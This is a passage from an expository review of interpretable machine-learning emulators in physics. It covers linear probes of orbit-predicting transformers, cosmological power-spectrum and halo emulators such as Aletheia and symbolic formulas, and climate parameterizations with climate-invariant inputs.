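Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it might destroy the thing researchers are looking for. A linear probe avoids this by leaving the network as it is. Researchers record its latent variables at some layer while it processes many orbits, and then fit a weighted sum of them to a known quantity, such as the force:

$$\hat F = w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+b$$

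Here the $h$ values are the latent variables, and only the probe's weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted. If the estimate $\hat F$ is accurate on new orbits, the network contains the force in an easily readable form. The probe has to be simple because a more powerful one could learn to calculate the force from the planet's position by itself.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with both linear probing and fine-tuning, and tested them on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range. A linear probe of the original transformer estimated the force with an average error of 24.5% and a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The same kind of probe on the input positions alone reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for part of the probe's accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole network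 to predict the force gave an average error of 81.5% and a correlation of 0.05.

They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. During fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read from the network, while mass stayed as readable as before. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, where all eight planets orbit the same star. It fits the larger test less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe the stars in those 10,000 systems as having varied masses, and the formulas were still nonsensical.

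Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found that none of their networks predicted a simulation of exploding stars well, and the linear probe's energy estimates were off by 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the energy from the new examples.

Even so, the original transformer didn't contain an exact version of Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 means a linear fit can explain at most 83% of the variation in the force. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's estimates, they got a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term that depended on distance and the star's mass.

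The two studies also test different things. The linear probe tests what the network contains after learning to predict orbits, which matters to someone who uses it only as an emulator. Anyone hoping to adapt the network to new problems in physics needs to know what it learns from further training, and the inductive-bias probe tests this.

### Three changes to the transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Vafa and colleagues' transformer hadn't learned the force, and changed three things about its design and training.

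The first change was to use continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary. Each bin starts with a random list of numbers, so before training, neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues applied a linear probe to the released transformer and found that the lists still gave a poor map of space after training, with an R² of 0.86. On this map, points on a circle became four blurred clouds. A network that can't recover positions accurately can't compute distances or forces accurately. Using fewer bins improved the map but made the positions coarser. Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem.

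But continuous coordinates cause another problem. To predict a long orbit, the network uses each prediction as an input for the next, so small errors accumulate, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit such errors because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of positions. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every amount of training data tested. Without the noise, they did worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had preferred bins.

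The third change was to shorten the network's memory, meaning the number of past positions it can use. Newton's laws require very few. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, then to a good approximation

$$r(t+\Delta t)=2\,r(t)-r(t-\Delta t)+a\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the effect of the acceleration $a$, which depends on the current position. Two past positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, whereas fitting an ellipse to noisy positions works much better with many of them.

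Liu and colleagues simulated single planets orbiting a fixed sun and recorded 100 positions for each, enough to cover at least one full orbit. They trained transformers with different memory lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The first was the strength of the force and its components. The second described the ellipse by its long and short axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the sun. The table shows the approximate R² for the best layer of each network.

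| Quantity | Memory of 2 positions | Memory of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 32% of the quantity's standard deviation, while 0.999 leaves about 3%. Liu and colleagues call the short-memory network Newtonian and the long-memory one Keplerian. At intermediate memory lengths, the force became steadily harder to read from the network as the memory grew, and the ellipse became easier to read.

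Two positions are enough here only because every simulated sun has the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied, so the same position could correspond to a weak or a strong acceleration. To estimate the acceleration, a network would need either at least a third position or the mass as an input. The right memory length therefore depends on which quantities are hidden, and Liu and colleagues could choose it because they already knew the law.

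### Why the Keplerian network predicts better

The Keplerian network was also the more accurate of the two. When Liu and colleagues gave each network the start of an orbit and had it predict the rest, networks with longer memories made smaller errors. A scientist who chose between the two by held-out testing would therefore pick the Keplerian network, in which the force is harder to read.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to noise. An ellipse is fixed by a few numbers that stay constant along the orbit, so a network can estimate them from many positions and average out the errors. A network given only two positions must estimate the planet's velocity from the difference between them. At the noise level that worked best in an earlier test, 0.1 per coordinate, that difference is uncertain by about 0.14. Dividing by the time step of 0.2 gives an uncertainty of about 0.7 in each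 component of the velocity, while a typical planet in these simulations moves at a speed of about 1. If the same noise level applied here, the two-position network had to learn from very poor velocity estimates. It also has no earlier positions with which to correct a bad prediction.

A computer using Newton's exact law could follow these orbits almost perfectly from an exact starting position and velocity. The short-memory network's errors come from having only a learned approximation to the law, and they carry over into every later step. Errors also built up in Lemos and colleagues' network, whose orbits drifted after a few months even though its design was Newtonian. Their long-term predictions improved when they replaced the learned force with a formula, so the gain came from having the exact law, not just a readable approximation to it.

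The Keplerian network is also no less explainable, because the axes of an ellipse are part of known physics, just as forces are. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Ziming Liu says that several different internal models can perform equally well when the only task is to predict planetary motion. He compares this to people who can judge the path of a thrown ball without knowing any equations.

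### What a Newtonian network might add

The usual argument for Newton's explanation is that it applies far more widely. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned the mechanism could handle situations unlike its training data, whereas one that fits curves could not. They present this as speculation, and their experiments don't test it. The blog post adds that a geometric approach fails for chaotic motion, but reports no experiment on that either.

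Neither network could have shown an advantage of this kind, because every orbit in both studies was an exact ellipse and the Keplerian description was always correct. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time. Vafa and colleagues included several planets but ignored the pull between them, and they calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position along its ellipse at any time.

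A second star would make it wrong, but the short-memory network might not do any better. That network takes only the position of one planet relative to one sun of fixed mass, so it would go on predicting the pull of the original sun even if a second star were added or the sun's mass changed. Lemos and colleagues' design could accept another body more easily, because it computes a force for each pair of bodies and adds the forces up. That advantage would come from the structure its builders chose, which a transformer doesn't gain just because a force can be read inside it.

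Other recent experiments support this distinction. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) tested two kinds of built-in structure separately. It reports that a network designed to conserve energy stayed stable over long predictions but did no better when the physics changed. A network whose force was proportional to the strength of the interaction, as an electric force is to charge, could extrapolate to an interaction of the opposite sign, which was absent from its training data. This structure didn't make long predictions more stable.

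The structure has to be right, though. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) describes similar networks that extrapolated well when their designers had supplied the correct dependence on the quantity being changed. Without it, changing the width of the simulated particles raised the error to 111 times its normal value, and changing an exponent in the formula for pressure raised it to about a billion times normal. A network given the missing dependence succeeded in the same tests.

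Vafa and colleagues offer some evidence from the board game Othello that the inductive bias of an ordinary network matters too. They trained five kinds of network to predict moves, and each one's top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. The networks differed in how far they generalised from the position on the board. Those that generalised from it more tended to learn new tasks about the board more accurately, with a correlation between 0.48 and 0.96 depending on the task. With so few kinds of network, this is suggestive at best, but networks that predicted legal moves about equally well did differ in how accurately they learned later tasks.

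### What a linear probe can't establish

The labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" are based on linear probes, which can recover a quantity from a network even if the network doesn't use it. The same caveat applies to the jet mass that physicists can recover from a classifier.

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the sun's mass never changes, so the current position completely determines the force. Two exact positions also determine the ellipse, at least approximately. Both networks therefore receive enough information to calculate the force and the ellipse. The probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract these quantities, and a network may accidentally make one easy to extract.

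In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed that a linear probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. They passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network with random weights. With about 100 latent variables, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. This works because a large set of random combinations usually contains enough variety for some weighted sum of them to match a smooth function.

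One of their remedies is to reverse the test and measure how much of the variation in the latent variables the physical quantity explains. It explained about 20% for the untrained network and 99% for a network trained to recover the numbers with a penalty that kept its weights small. Probing an untrained copy of each orbit transformer would also help to show how much of the 0.999 for force came from training. The comparison between memory lengths already provides some control, since the same kind of probe gave clearly different results for the two networks.

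A more direct test is to change the information inside the network and check whether the prediction changes. Liao and Cao (2026) did this with energy and other conserved quantities in *The Objective Decides*. They trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a linear probe could read the energy from its latent variables with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the latent variables that the probe was reading with its value from another pendulum state. If the network used that part, the prediction should have shifted in line with the other state's energy, but the correlation between the two changes was −0.01. For a planet under an inverse-square force, the R² for energy was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02.

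This makes physical sense, because a network that has a pendulum's angle and speed can calculate its next state without working out its energy. Liao and Cao also caution that their test can underestimate how much a network uses a quantity if the network stores it in several places, because they replace only one copy. But even among models whose probes all had an R² of 1.00, their measure of use had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on unfamiliar data, so the test can reveal differences that probes miss.

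Force could well turn out differently from energy, because the planet's next position depends directly on its acceleration. One could test this by replacing the force in the short-memory transformer with a larger value and checking whether the predicted planet moves closer to the sun by the amount Newton's laws require. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, which show that the force can be read from the network but not whether the network uses it to predict the planet's position.

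Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. Liu and colleagues looked for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already described them, and they list this as a limitation of their method. A network trained on a less familiar system might use a quantity that has no name, and researchers wouldn't know to probe for it. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

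## Cosmic structure emulated with physical variables and formulas

Cosmologists have tried to make an emulator's physics visible from the start, which is more direct than probing a trained network for known physics. Some choose inputs with a clear physical role, some use a formula as the emulator, and some make a network pass all its information through a few latent variables. Much of this work concerns the matter power spectrum, which cosmologists use to compare theories with maps of galaxies.

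### The matter power spectrum and a conventional emulator

Matter forms a web of clumps and filaments. Theories predict the statistics of this web, not the position of each clump. Cosmologists treat the density of matter as a sum of waves of many lengths, and the matter power spectrum, $P(k)$, gives the typical squared amplitude of the waves with wavenumber $k$. The wavenumber is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength, so a large $k$ means a small scale. As $k$ increases, the spectrum rises to a broad peak and then falls, with small wiggles left by sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe.

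On large scales, each wave grows independently, so programs such as CLASS can compute the spectrum from linear equations. On smaller scales, gravity couples the waves, so accurate predictions require simulations that follow billions of particles.

New surveys will measure so many galaxies that errors in the predictions could exceed the errors in the data. In *CSST Cosmological Emulator I* (2025), Chen, Yu and colleagues aim for an accuracy of 1%, which they consider necessary for the planned Chinese Space Station Telescope (CSST) survey. On large scales, an emulator that overpredicted the spectrum by 2% would lead cosmologists to underestimate the density variations by about 1%, because the spectrum depends on the square of those variations.

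Their emulator takes eight parameters. Two are densities of matter, two describe the initial fluctuations, two describe dark energy, and the others are the expansion rate and the total mass of the neutrinos. They ran 129 simulations, each with 29 billion particles. The emulator's predictions were accurate to 1% for wavelengths down to about a megaparsec (3.3 million light-years) and for times since the universe was a third of its present size. It also covers somewhat earlier times, but the 1% figure doesn't apply to them.

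This accuracy depends on limiting the ranges of the inputs. With a fixed number of simulations, wider parameter ranges leave larger gaps between the training runs. FrankenEmu, an earlier emulator, for example, added a parameter and covered smaller scales and earlier times than its predecessor, and its errors grew from about 1% to as much as 5%. Chen and colleagues therefore built a trial emulator from an approximate formula that takes little computing, and adjusted each parameter's range until at least 68% of the trial errors were below 1%.

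The limits on dark energy matter most here. Dark energy makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, and its effect depends on $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard theory, $w$ is always −1. To allow for change, cosmologists often write

$$w=w_0+w_a(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today. Chen and colleagues allowed $w_0$ between −1.3 and −0.7 and $w_a$ between −0.5 and 0.5. They had narrowed the second range because universes in which structure grew very differently from the standard theory made the whole emulator less accurate.

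But data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a large galaxy survey, favour dark energy that changes over time when cosmologists combine them with other measurements. One such combination has its best fit at $w_0=-0.65$ and $w_a=-1.27$, which means that $w$ was about −1.29 when the universe was half its present size. Both values are outside the CSST emulator's ranges, so cosmologists can't use it to study this result, which is the kind of surprise that worried Hogg and Villar.

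Researchers can switch to an emulator trained over a wider range of parameters. *Cosmological inference from a joint DESI DR1 full-shape power spectrum and bispectrum* (2026) uses one emulator of the linear spectrum for the standard theory and another for dark energy that changes over time, because the second has a wider training range. But widening the range in the usual way requires more simulations or loses some accuracy.

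### Evolution mapping

In 2022, Ariel Sánchez and colleagues proposed a different solution, which they call evolution mapping. They divide the cosmological parameters into two groups. Shape parameters, such as the physical densities of ordinary and dark matter, determine how the strength of the waves varies with their length. Evolution parameters, which include all the dark energy parameters, only make all the waves in the linear spectrum stronger or weaker together.

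The amplitude of the waves can therefore stand in for all the evolution parameters and for time as well. Sánchez, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Aletheia*, measure it with $\sigma_{12}$, the typical relative variation in density between spheres with a radius of 12 megaparsecs. For the linear spectrum, the relation is exact:

$$P_L(k\mid z,\Theta_s,\Theta_e)=P_L(k\mid\Theta_s,\sigma_{12})$$

Here $z$ is the redshift (which labels the time), $\Theta_s$ stands for the shape parameters, and $\Theta_e$ stands for the evolution parameters. Suppose two universes have the same shape parameters but different dark energy, and $\sigma_{12}$ reaches 0.6 after six billion years in one and after seven billion in the other. Their linear spectra at those two moments are identical.

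Cosmologists traditionally use $\sigma_8$ as the amplitude, which refers to spheres with a radius of $8/h$ megaparsecs, where $h$ is the expansion rate in standard units. The value of $h^2$ is the sum of all the physical densities, including that of dark energy, so the size of the spheres depends on both groups of parameters, which hides the simple relation. Because $\sigma_8$ and $\sigma_{12}$ are both dimensionless, dimensional analysis can't show that $\sigma_{12}$ is the better input, and choosing it requires knowledge of how structure grows.

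The relation is only approximate on small scales because the waves no longer evolve independently there (*Evolution mapping II*, 2024). Sánchez and colleagues found that universes with the same shape parameters and the same $\sigma_{12}$ differ by a fraction of a per cent to a few per cent. The differences increase towards small scales and with stronger clumping.

They trace these differences to how structure grew in the recent past. The relevant quantity is $x=\Omega_m/f^2$, where $\Omega_m$ is matter's share of the total energy density and $f$ is the rate at which structure grows. They average $x$ over recent growth to get $\tilde x$. The emulator then has the form

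$$P\approx P_{\rm DW}\;B(\Theta_s,\sigma_{12})\,\bigl[1+R'(\Theta_s,\sigma_{12})\,(\tilde x-\tilde x_0)\bigr]$$

where every factor except $\tilde x-\tilde x_0$ also depends on $k$. The first factor, $P_{\rm DW}$, is the linear spectrum with its wiggles damped, which a standard program can calculate. The factor $B$ adds the effect of gravity on small scales for a reference growth history. The bracket corrects for a different history, with $\tilde x_0$ as the reference value. Only $B$ and $R'$ come from machine learning, and each needs just four cosmological inputs (three shape parameters and $\sigma_{12}$) plus the wavenumber.

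To learn $B$, Sánchez and colleagues chose 100 combinations of the four inputs and ran a pair of simulations for each until $\sigma_{12}$ reached the chosen value. These simulations all assumed the standard theory of dark energy. To learn $R'$, they ran five smaller simulations per combination, varying the amount of dark energy or the curvature of space. The 700 simulations contained about 3.4 trillion particles, only slightly fewer than the roughly 3.7 trillion used for the CSST emulator. But the resulting emulator covers many more kinds of dark energy.

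The first test used ten simulated universes, nine of them with changing dark energy. The scatter in Aletheia's errors was about 0.2%, compared with about 1% for EuclidEmulator2, a widely used conventional emulator. Ten universes are a small sample, though. The test simulations also had the same resolution as Aletheia's training simulations, which may have favored Aletheia.

In the second test, Sánchez and colleagues simulated the best-fitting DESI universe, whose $w_a$ is almost twice what EuclidEmulator2 allows. Aletheia's predictions were within 1% on small scales, where random variation between simulations matters least. The emulator was extrapolating in terms of the original parameters, but this universe's $\sigma_{12}$ is 0.823 today, well within the training range of 0.2 to 1.0, and its shape parameters are ordinary. The pendulum emulator with dimensionless inputs handled rescaled masses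 for a similar reason, although the relation was exact in that case.

A cosmologist can also see from the equation when to be careful. The correction assumes that the spectrum responds in proportion to $\tilde x-\tilde x_0$, which simulations support for differences of a few hundredths. Users can calculate this difference before making any prediction, and a much larger value would be outside the tested range. The method also assumes that dark energy doesn't form clumps and that linear growth is the same on all scales. Heavy neutrinos break the second assumption, and other researchers have extended the framework to include them.

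The newest emulator of this kind predicts the halo mass function, the number of dark-matter halos of each mass, which cosmologists need to interpret counts of galaxy clusters. Fiorilli, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in a second paper titled *Aletheia*, reused the same simulations and two steps. Across 11 test universes, ten of them with changing dark energy, the errors were nearly always below 5% and usually much smaller. Errors at recent times were clearly larger without the correction for growth history, so this physically based correction improved the predictions.

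A version of the CSST emulator for halos did about as well in the universes it covered, apart from an offset of a few per cent at the present day. It couldn't make predictions for two others, including the DESI best fit. Fiorilli and colleagues call their emulator's range for dark energy "virtually unlimited". That seems too strong, because the emulator also relies on a correction tested only for small changes in growth history.

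They also compared the emulator with an explicit formula from their earlier work. The formula includes the same dependence on growth history and was about as accurate in these tests, although they had calibrated it using two universes with changing dark energy.

### Formulas instead of networks

Long before they used neural networks, cosmologists worked out formulas for the power spectrum by hand, with errors from a few per cent to tens of per cent. Symbolic regression has made such formulas much more accurate. *A precise symbolic emulator of the linear matter power spectrum* (2023) began a series of these formulas, and *syren-halofit* (2024) extended the approach to small scales. Its errors are about one per cent, and it is faster to evaluate than numerical emulators.

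Bartlett and Pandey (2025), in *Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology*, widened the parameter ranges and added formulas for other quantities. The simplest gives the growth factor $D$, the amount by which density variations have grown on large scales. With their fitted numbers inserted, it is

$$D\approx a\,\sqrt{\frac{0.723^{2/3}+1.204}{(0.723+r)^{2/3}+1.204}},\qquad r=\frac{(1-\Omega_m)\,a^3}{\Omega_m}$$

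where $\Omega_m$ is now matter's share of the energy density today, and $r$ is the density of dark energy divided by that of matter when the universe had size $a$. If matter makes up 30% of the total today, $r$ is 2.33 and $D$ is about 0.78. Without dark energy it would be 1, so dark energy has reduced the growth by 22%.

A physicist can read from this formula how structure grows at early and late times. At early times $r$ is almost zero, the square root is 1, and structure grows in proportion to $a$. In the distant future $r$ becomes very large, the square root shrinks in proportion to $1/a$, and growth stops. The search program found the general form in ten seconds, and Bartlett and Pandey then fixed the overall factor and the power of 2/3 to impose these two limits. The numbers 0.723 and 1.204 have no physical meaning and only improve the fit. The error is below 0.05% over the training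 range and even smaller at earlier times.

The formula for the linear power spectrum is much longer. It multiplies an older, smooth approximation by a correction $F$, with

$$\ln F\approx f_1\,(f_2\cos f_3+f_4)+f_5$$

Each $f$ is itself an expression containing the cosmological parameters, and all but $f_5$ also contain $k$. Written out, the formula has 167 symbols. Bartlett and Pandey plotted the parts to find out what they do:

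| Part | Its effect |
|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Corrects the older formula at small scales, where that formula neglects the pressure of ordinary matter |
| $f_2$ and $f_4$ | Confine the wiggles to a limited range of scales |
| $\cos f_3$ | Produces the wiggles |
| $f_5$ | Makes the correction vanish on the largest scales |

The typical error was 0.6%, compared with 3% for the older formula with its wiggles included. But Bartlett and Pandey say that the equations can't generally be interpreted just by looking at them, and that a different random seed could have produced a different formula. The formula's parts have clear effects, but the physics doesn't require their exact form. In the search for planetary forces, by contrast, there was a simple law for the program to find.

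*An Interpretable and Physics-Informed Emulator for the Linear Matter Power Spectrum* (Orjuela-Quintana, Sapone and Nesseris, 2024) builds in more of the physics before the search. It separates the spectrum into a smooth part and a wiggly part, which has terms for the strength, damping and spacing of the sound waves. After training on spectra for only 64 combinations of parameters, the emulator had an average error of about 0.4%. But its parameter ranges are much narrower than Bartlett and Pandey's, with the expansion rate $h$ running from 0.65 to 0.75 instead of 0.5 to 0.9.

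The separation was useful when they turned to a theory of modified gravity. They kept the structure of the formula and changed only the smooth part. The new formula reproduced the theory's spectra with average errors of 1.5% to 1.8%, which allowed them to study how the theory would affect the wiggles, which astronomers use as a standard length for measuring cosmic distances. A network without separate parts would have needed retraining and would have had no obvious place to make the change.

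Reading a formula can also reveal errors at the extremes. Bartlett and Pandey's correction must vanish on the largest scales, where the older formula is already right. The search program had returned a constant for $f_5$ that didn't guarantee this, so they calculated the limit of the other terms and replaced the constant. *syren-baryon* (2025), which provides formulas for the effect of gas on the power spectrum, similarly requires gas to have no effect on the largest scales, where it can't have moved far enough, or at very early times, when it hasn't had time to act. A physicist can prove that a formula obeys such a limit, while testing a network at many points could only suggest that it does.

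### Formulas compared with a network for speed

To test their formulas in a full analysis, Bartlett and Pandey invented data resembling the first year of the Dark Energy Survey, a map of galaxy positions and shapes. They then estimated 25 parameters in several ways:

| Source of the predictions | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Standard programs | 72 hours | 128 processor cores |
| Older formula for the linear spectrum | 9.3 hours | One graphics processor |
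| CosmoPower, a neural network | 3.5 hours | One graphics processor |
| New formulas | 1.2 hours | One graphics processor |

The new formulas gave results consistent with the standard programs. The comparison with those programs exaggerates how much speed the formulas added, because the hardware and the method of exploring the parameters also differed. The new formulas were about three times as fast as CosmoPower, but most of that gain came from the formulas for distance and growth. Replacing only the network's power spectrum with a formula increased the speed by about 20%, and neither version had been optimised.

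The emulators' errors were small compared with the effect of a routine choice elsewhere in the analysis. Two standard ways of interpolating the distribution of galaxy distances gave predictions that differed by up to a few per cent, much more than the formulas differed from the program they replaced.

For small scales, Bartlett and Pandey emulated halofit, an approximation that earlier researchers had fitted to 16 simulations. Chen and colleagues think even improved approximations of this type are inadequate for some measurements with the newest surveys. Even if researchers can read every term of a halofit emulator, their results can still contain halofit's errors.

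A formula can therefore be readable without being fully explained. The growth factor is explained fairly well, since its variable and both limits come from known physics. The long formula for the power spectrum is explained in outline, but its details came from the search. According to Gambhir and colleagues, the shape of the traditional formulas for the halo mass function is as unexplained as that of the halo density formula. Fiorilli and colleagues supply part of the missing explanation by connecting departures from a single universal curve to the shape of the linear spectrum and the history of growth.

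### Halos described by three latent variables

Luisa Lucie-Smith and colleagues started with a neural network and limited how much information could pass through it. The first half of the network compresses a simulated halo into a few latent variables, and the second half uses only those variables and a distance from the halo's centre to predict the density there (Lucie-Smith, 2024, *Explainable deep learning models for cosmological structure formation*). Repeating the training with two, three and four latent variables let them see how many the task required.

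The training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\rm pred}+\beta\,D_{\rm KL}$$

The first term measures the error in the predicted density. The second is a penalty that grows as the latent variables depart from independent normal distributions, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty tends to make each latent variable describe a separate property; without it, the network could mix the halo's overall density and its slope in every variable.

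To find out which property, the researchers used mutual information, which for two quantities $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X,Y)=\iint p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

If the quantities are independent, the joint probability $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)p(y)$, so the logarithm and the mutual information are both zero. Mutual information is larger when you can learn more about one quantity from the other. For two normally distributed quantities, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a correlation of 0.9 to 0.83 nats. Unlike correlation, mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships.

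Researchers measured how strongly each latent variable was related to the halo's density at each distance from the centre. They also changed one latent variable at a time to see how the predicted halo changed. Three variables were enough to describe halos out to their outskirts: one for the overall density, one for the inner slope and one for the outer slope.

This evidence is stronger than a linear probe's because the second half of the network gets all its information about the halo from the latent variables. Its predictions must therefore depend on them, and changing one variable shows its effect directly.

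Lucie-Smith and colleagues trained the network only on halos as they are today, then compared its latent variables with the mass each halo had at earlier times. The inner slope was related to the halo's early growth, which cosmologists already knew. The outer slope was related to how quickly the halo had gained mass recently, and they present as a new finding that a single component is enough to describe this dependence. The latent variables shared at most a few tenths of a nat of mutual information with past mass, so they contain some information about a halo's history but far from all of it.

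The team applied the same approach to subhalos, which are smaller clumps inside larger halos, and to the halo mass function. Each time, three latent variables were enough:

| What the network describes | First variable | Second variable | Third variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halos | Overall density | Inner slope | Outer slope |
| Subhalos | Overall density | Inner shape | How much of the outer part is missing |
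| Halo mass function | Overall strength of clumping | How clumping changes with halo mass | Recent growth and the amount of radiation in the early universe |

Subhalos lose their outer parts to the gravity of the larger halo, which accounts for their third variable. This variable was related to what happened to the subhalo after it fell into the larger halo, while the overall density was related to its earlier history. Lucie-Smith plans to use the second half of the network to supply density profiles for subhalos that astronomers detect by how they bend light from more distant galaxies. The properties astronomers infer for these subhalos depend strongly on the profile they assume.

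The halo mass function is the closest of the three to emulation, because its network predicts the number of halos from the power spectrum. The network's third variable partly agrees with evolution mapping, which uses a physical argument to reach a similar conclusion, that recent growth affects the number of halos.

But the agreement isn't complete. Giving the network the growth of structure as an extra input didn't improve its predictions, whereas Fiorilli and colleagues needed a separate correction for growth history. This is probably because the network was trained on only a limited family of universes, in which the parameters that control growth can already be inferred from the power spectrum. That might not hold for a less familiar kind of dark energy. The training data also came from an earlier emulator, Aemulus, rather than directly from simulations, so the third variable could partly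 reflect that emulator's errors.

The method also doesn't name the variables. People decided which quantities to compare them with, as they do with probes. This is much easier with three variables than with thousands, and researchers could at least see if one matched nothing known. Gambhir and colleagues, who include Lucie-Smith, report an argument that latent variables with separate meanings are difficult to obtain without assumptions built into the model, the data or the training, so the result depends partly on the researchers' choices.

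### Physics in the training and physics in the design

In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, the philosopher Helen Meskhidze compares two examples from astronomy to examine whether machine learning with built-in physics is easier to interpret. The standard is functional transparency, which means knowing the general rules by which a model turns inputs into outputs.

The first example is a network that models the place where the wind of particles from the Sun suddenly slows down. Its developers trained it on simulations and added a penalty for violating the equation that describes the gas. It needed a fraction of the data an ordinary network would. They also said it could discover the underlying physics, but this meant estimating one number in an equation they had supplied. Meskhidze finds no gain in interpretability, because the developers couldn't tell how the training balanced the penalty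 against the data, or whether the network satisfied the equation.

The second example is a neural network that predicts gravity near asteroids, whose irregular shapes make the usual mathematical series fail close to the surface. Over three versions, John Martin and Hanspeter Schaub changed the network's design, rescaled its output so that the weak gravity far from the asteroid would count in training, and combined the network with a simple model of gravity. Meskhidze argues that these changes did make the network more interpretable, because the researchers learned how each part affected its behaviour and had more reason to believe it used the right physical relationship.

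I find the second conclusion less convincing than the first. Controlling how a network trains is useful, but it doesn't reveal what the network computes. Including the simple gravity model brings the clearest gain, since a physicist knows what that part contributes.

Meskhidze also thinks ordinary emulators don't need to be interpretable. They interpolate between simulations, and anyone who wants a physical explanation can go back to the simulation. Gambhir and colleagues hold a similar view, and Hogg and Villar's objection applies to both, because researchers may go back only when a result surprises them.

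Evolution mapping doesn't fit fully into either of Meskhidze's two categories, because most of its physics is in the choice of inputs. It still provides some functional transparency. A cosmologist knows that dark energy can affect Aletheia's prediction only through the linear spectrum, $\sigma_{12}$ and a small correction for growth history, even though the learned factors $B$ and $R'$ have no simple formula. Sánchez and colleagues went back to the simulation for the best-fitting DESI universe, but an analysis of the DESI data would need predictions for many thousands of other universes that nobody will simulate. Dark energy affects those predictions through the same few inputs, which gives a reason to expect similar accuracy as long as the inputs stay within the tested ranges.

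## Climate emulators whose inputs stay valid in a warmer world

The cosmological emulator Aletheia could handle unfamiliar kinds of dark energy because its inputs stayed within their usual ranges. Climate scientists have tried a similar approach to make emulators trained on one climate work in a warmer one.

### Clouds and turbulence inside a grid cell

A climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells, often about 100 kilometres wide, and computes the average temperature, humidity and wind in each. Well-established equations describe how air moves between cells. But a storm cloud may be only a few kilometres wide, and the eddies near the ground are much smaller, so the model can't represent them directly. It estimates their combined effect from the cell's averages, using approximate formulas called parameterizations. These formulas give tendencies, the rates at which the small processes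 heat, moisten or accelerate the air.

Parameterizations rely partly on empirical rules and add a lot of uncertainty to climate projections. In *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) note that the latest climate models give between 2 and 5 °C of warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Much of that range comes from differences in how clouds respond.

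Simulations with cells a few kilometres wide represent storms much better, but they take too much computing for long projections. Researchers therefore run them briefly, average the results over larger cells, and train a network to predict the tendencies from those averages. The network then replaces the parameterization in the coarse model. Researchers can also train a network on an existing parameterization to save computing time.

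### Inputs that change less with warming

Warmer air can hold more water vapour. Near sea level, a kilogram of saturated air contains about 21 grams of vapour at 26 °C and 33 grams at 34 °C. If a network was trained only on the cooler climate, an input of 27 grams is outside its training range, and its output may be badly wrong.

The physics of cloud formation changes much less. It depends largely on how close the air is to saturation, which relative humidity measures:

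$$\mathrm{RH}=\frac{q}{q_{\rm sat}(T,p)}$$

Here $q$ is the amount of vapour and $q_{\rm sat}$ is the amount at saturation for the air's temperature $T$ and pressure $p$. Air with 17 grams at 26 °C and air with 27 grams at 34 °C both have a relative humidity of about 80%, so a network that receives relative humidity still gets an input within the range it was trained on.

Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replaced three inputs in this way:

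| Original input | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Amount of water vapour | Relative humidity |
| Temperature | Buoyancy of an idealised plume of air rising from near the surface |
| Energy carried upwards by evaporation | The same energy flow, adjusted for how dry the air near the surface is |

They looked for quantities whose distributions hardly changed between climates. Unlike the inputs of the pendulum emulator, these quantities don't have to be dimensionless. Buoyancy, for example, has units of acceleration.

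Their main test used simulations of a planet covered entirely by ocean, with a small cloud simulation inside each grid cell. They trained networks on a climate 4 °C colder than the reference and tested them on one 4 °C warmer than the reference. They fitted linear regressions for comparison. The table gives the mean squared errors, in $\mathrm{W^2\,m^{-4}}$.

| Model | New data from the cold climate | Data from the warm climate |
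|---|---|---|
| Network with original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network with replaced inputs | 169 | 422 |
| Linear regression with original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression with replaced inputs | 295 | 671 |

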